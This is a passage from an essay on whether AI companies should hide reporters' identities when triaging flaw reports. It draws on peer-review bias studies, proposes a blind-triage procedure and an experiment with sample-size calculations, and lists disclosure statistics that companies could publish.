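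Other studies are less consistent. Tomkins and colleagues summarise an experiment by Rebecca Blank with 1,498 economics papers. Hiding names made no significant difference to authors at the top or bottom institutions, but those at middling ones did better when reviewers could see their names. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers saw names. The comparison adjusted for each conference's size, age and reputation, but conferences that hide names may differ in other ways.

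### From papers to flaw reports

Reviewers have to judge whether an economic theory is interesting, which no test can settle, whereas triagers can often check a reported attack by running the steps in the report. If Huber's reviewers relied on Smith's name because they had little other evidence, a reporter's name should matter much less for a working exploit. It could matter a lot for reports of deceit or flattery, which are harder to check.

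Triagers also face different incentives from peer reviewers. Rejecting a Nobel laureate's paper may be embarrassing, but wrongly rejecting a report can leave users exposed to a flaw. That risk might make triagers more careful with every report, or especially reluctant to reject one from a famous researcher.

The null result from Çetin and colleagues doesn't rule out an effect of who sends the notice. In the larger round, each sender's notices went to about 60 websites. With groups that small, an experiment would reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more in the share of sites cleaned, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

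### Hiding the reporter until the verdict

Blind triage could work as follows:

1. Software gives each report a number and removes the sender's name, username, email address, employer, reputation score and badges.
2. A staff member outside the triage team removes identifying details from attachments, such as an account name in a screenshot.
3. The triager tests the report and records whether it is valid and how serious it is.
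4. The system then reveals the sender. The triager can still change the verdict but has to give a reason, which stays on record.

The fourth step makes it possible to check whether names change decisions. Tomkins and colleagues did something similar when they revealed authors' names to all reviewers after the initial scores. Reviewers who had just learned the names then changed 41 scores, and those who had known them from the start changed 32, but the difference was not significant. This suggests that revealing names late needn't undo the benefit of hiding them at first, although reviewers were also discussing the papers at that point.

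The company still needs to know who the reporter is for some purposes, but the triager rarely does.

| Purpose | Who needs the identity | When |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Nobody, if the platform forwards messages | During triage |
| Limits on spam and repeated abuse | Software that counts reports per account | On arrival |
| Finding a conversation in the company's logs | A staff member outside triage | During triage |
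| Payment, tax and sanctions checks | Payments staff | After the verdict |
| Credit and agreeing a publication date | The disclosure team | After the verdict |

Fully anonymous reporters could get everything in the table except payment and public credit if they had a private link for messages. The company might need to reveal an identity early if a report suggested that someone was threatening users or selling their data.

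Removing names from reports won't always conceal who wrote them. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that could identify who wrote 40 to 50 per cent of anonymous papers, and 80 per cent when the author had at least 100 earlier papers. A triager may likewise recognise a veteran's favourite tool or writing style. If veterans are easy to recognise, the triager can guess that everyone else is a newcomer. Standard fields would help, because they leave less room for personal style.

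### The evidence that blind triage discards

A reporter's record is useful evidence, so hiding it makes reports harder to assess. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, says that AI models now find flaws about as well as almost any researcher, and that maintainers can run the models themselves. He thinks the hard part is working out which findings are real, and that outsiders can't help much with this unless the maintainers already trust them. If he is right, blind triage would hide the most valuable thing about a report, which is whether it comes from someone the maintainers trust.

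His argument is strongest for flaws in public source code. But if a stranger's medical record appears in a customer's chat, a maintainer can't find it by running a model over the code, and the customer who saw it may never have reported a flaw before.

Reading every report in random order would also take a lot of time, and Stenberg said in an October 2026 talk that better reports take longer to assess. But a company can have software use reputation to put likely valid reports first, while triagers judge each report without seeing who sent it or that person's reputation. Some randomly chosen reports from newcomers should also go near the top, or triagers will learn that the first reports of the day come from veterans.

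The loss is more serious when a test fails. Take the veteran and the newcomer from the earlier example, whose identical reports had 82 and 25 per cent chances of being valid. Suppose a triager follows the steps once and can't reproduce the flaw, which happens with 40 per cent of valid reports and 99 per cent of invalid ones. The chances fall to about 65 per cent for the veteran's report and 12 per cent for the newcomer's. It makes sense to spend another hour on the veteran's report, but a blind triager can't tell which one it is.

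One solution is to keep such reports open as "not yet reproduced" and ask the sender for more detail. If that fails, the company could reveal the sender's record and use it to decide how much more time to spend. It would still need new evidence before accepting the report, whoever sent it.

Some evidence suggests that hiding names can improve decisions. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the switch. Papers that reviewers rejected under the old system later received more citations than those rejected under the new one, which suggests that blind reviewers were better at identifying weak papers. Because the study compared papers from before and after the switch, other changes at the conference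 could have contributed to these results.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that sends identical flaw reports to an AI company under different reporters' profiles. The company would have to agree to it, because outsiders who sent reports under invented profiles would waste its staff's time and probably break its rules.

The company could start with flaws that its own testers had just found and already passed to engineers, so a wrong verdict wouldn't delay repairs. Researchers would write 385 reports about these flaws. Two triage teams with separate queues would each receive every report, one under a veteran's profile and the other under a newcomer's. A coin toss would decide which team saw which profile. This would keep a strict team or a well-written report from favouring one group. Some reports would include steps that anyone can run, and others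 only a transcript.

The number 385 comes from a standard formula for comparing two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

reports per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a nonexistent difference to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If triagers accept 60 per cent of the veteran's reports and 50 per cent of the newcomer's, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or about 385. The required number rises steeply as the difference shrinks.

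| Veteran's acceptance rate | Newcomer's acceptance rate | Reports per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 91 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 55% | 50% | 1,562 |

These figures treat the two groups as independent. Sending the same texts to both teams should make the experiment somewhat more sensitive.

Checking all 770 reports would take 2,310 hours at three hours each, more than a year's work for one person. If they were all jailbreaks that took 15 minutes each to test, it would take about 193 hours. The experiment should also record how long triagers took to respond and how serious they judged each flaw to be. It couldn't measure repairs, because the engineers would already know about the flaws.

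Inventing profiles means deceiving the triagers. Tomkins and colleagues decided not to lie to any participant, and required that a paper's chance of acceptance not depend on its place in the experiment. An AI company could tell triagers that some reports during the coming year would be tests, without saying which. The triagers might then be more careful than usual, which would make any bias look smaller.

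Instead of using fake reports, a company could randomly hide the reporter's profile on half of its real ones. If hiding profiles narrowed the gap in acceptance rates between veterans and newcomers, the profiles must have been affecting decisions. This would add little work, but detecting a ten-point change in the gap would take roughly 3,100 reports, because the company would be comparing two differences, each with its own random error.

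### Figures that companies could publish

Outsiders seldom see how companies handle reports. Bijmans, Van Eeten and van Wegberg, in *Tickets to Hide*, got access to a company's internal systems to study its handling of abuse reports only through a collaboration with Dutch law enforcement. AI companies could make such measures unnecessary by publishing these figures every year, separately for first-time reporters, people with accepted reports, invited testers and anonymous senders:

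- the number of reports received, and the share that a person read;
- the median time to a first reply from a person;
- the share accepted, by type of flaw, channel and strength of proof;
- the share of accepted flaws that the company fixed within 90 days, and the share that still worked when it tested them again;
- the share of rejections that it later reversed.

The last figure can mislead, because a veteran may know how to appeal while a newcomer gives up. A company could instead take 200 rejected reports from each group and have different staff reassess them without knowing who sent them. If they found 20 valid reports from newcomers and six from veterans, the company would know it was missing more real flaws from newcomers, whether because of bias or because their reports were harder to follow.

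A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 could provide some of this information. According to Knight, it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database. If the database recorded the type of reporter and the date of each repair, researchers could compare companies without relying on what each one chooses to publish.
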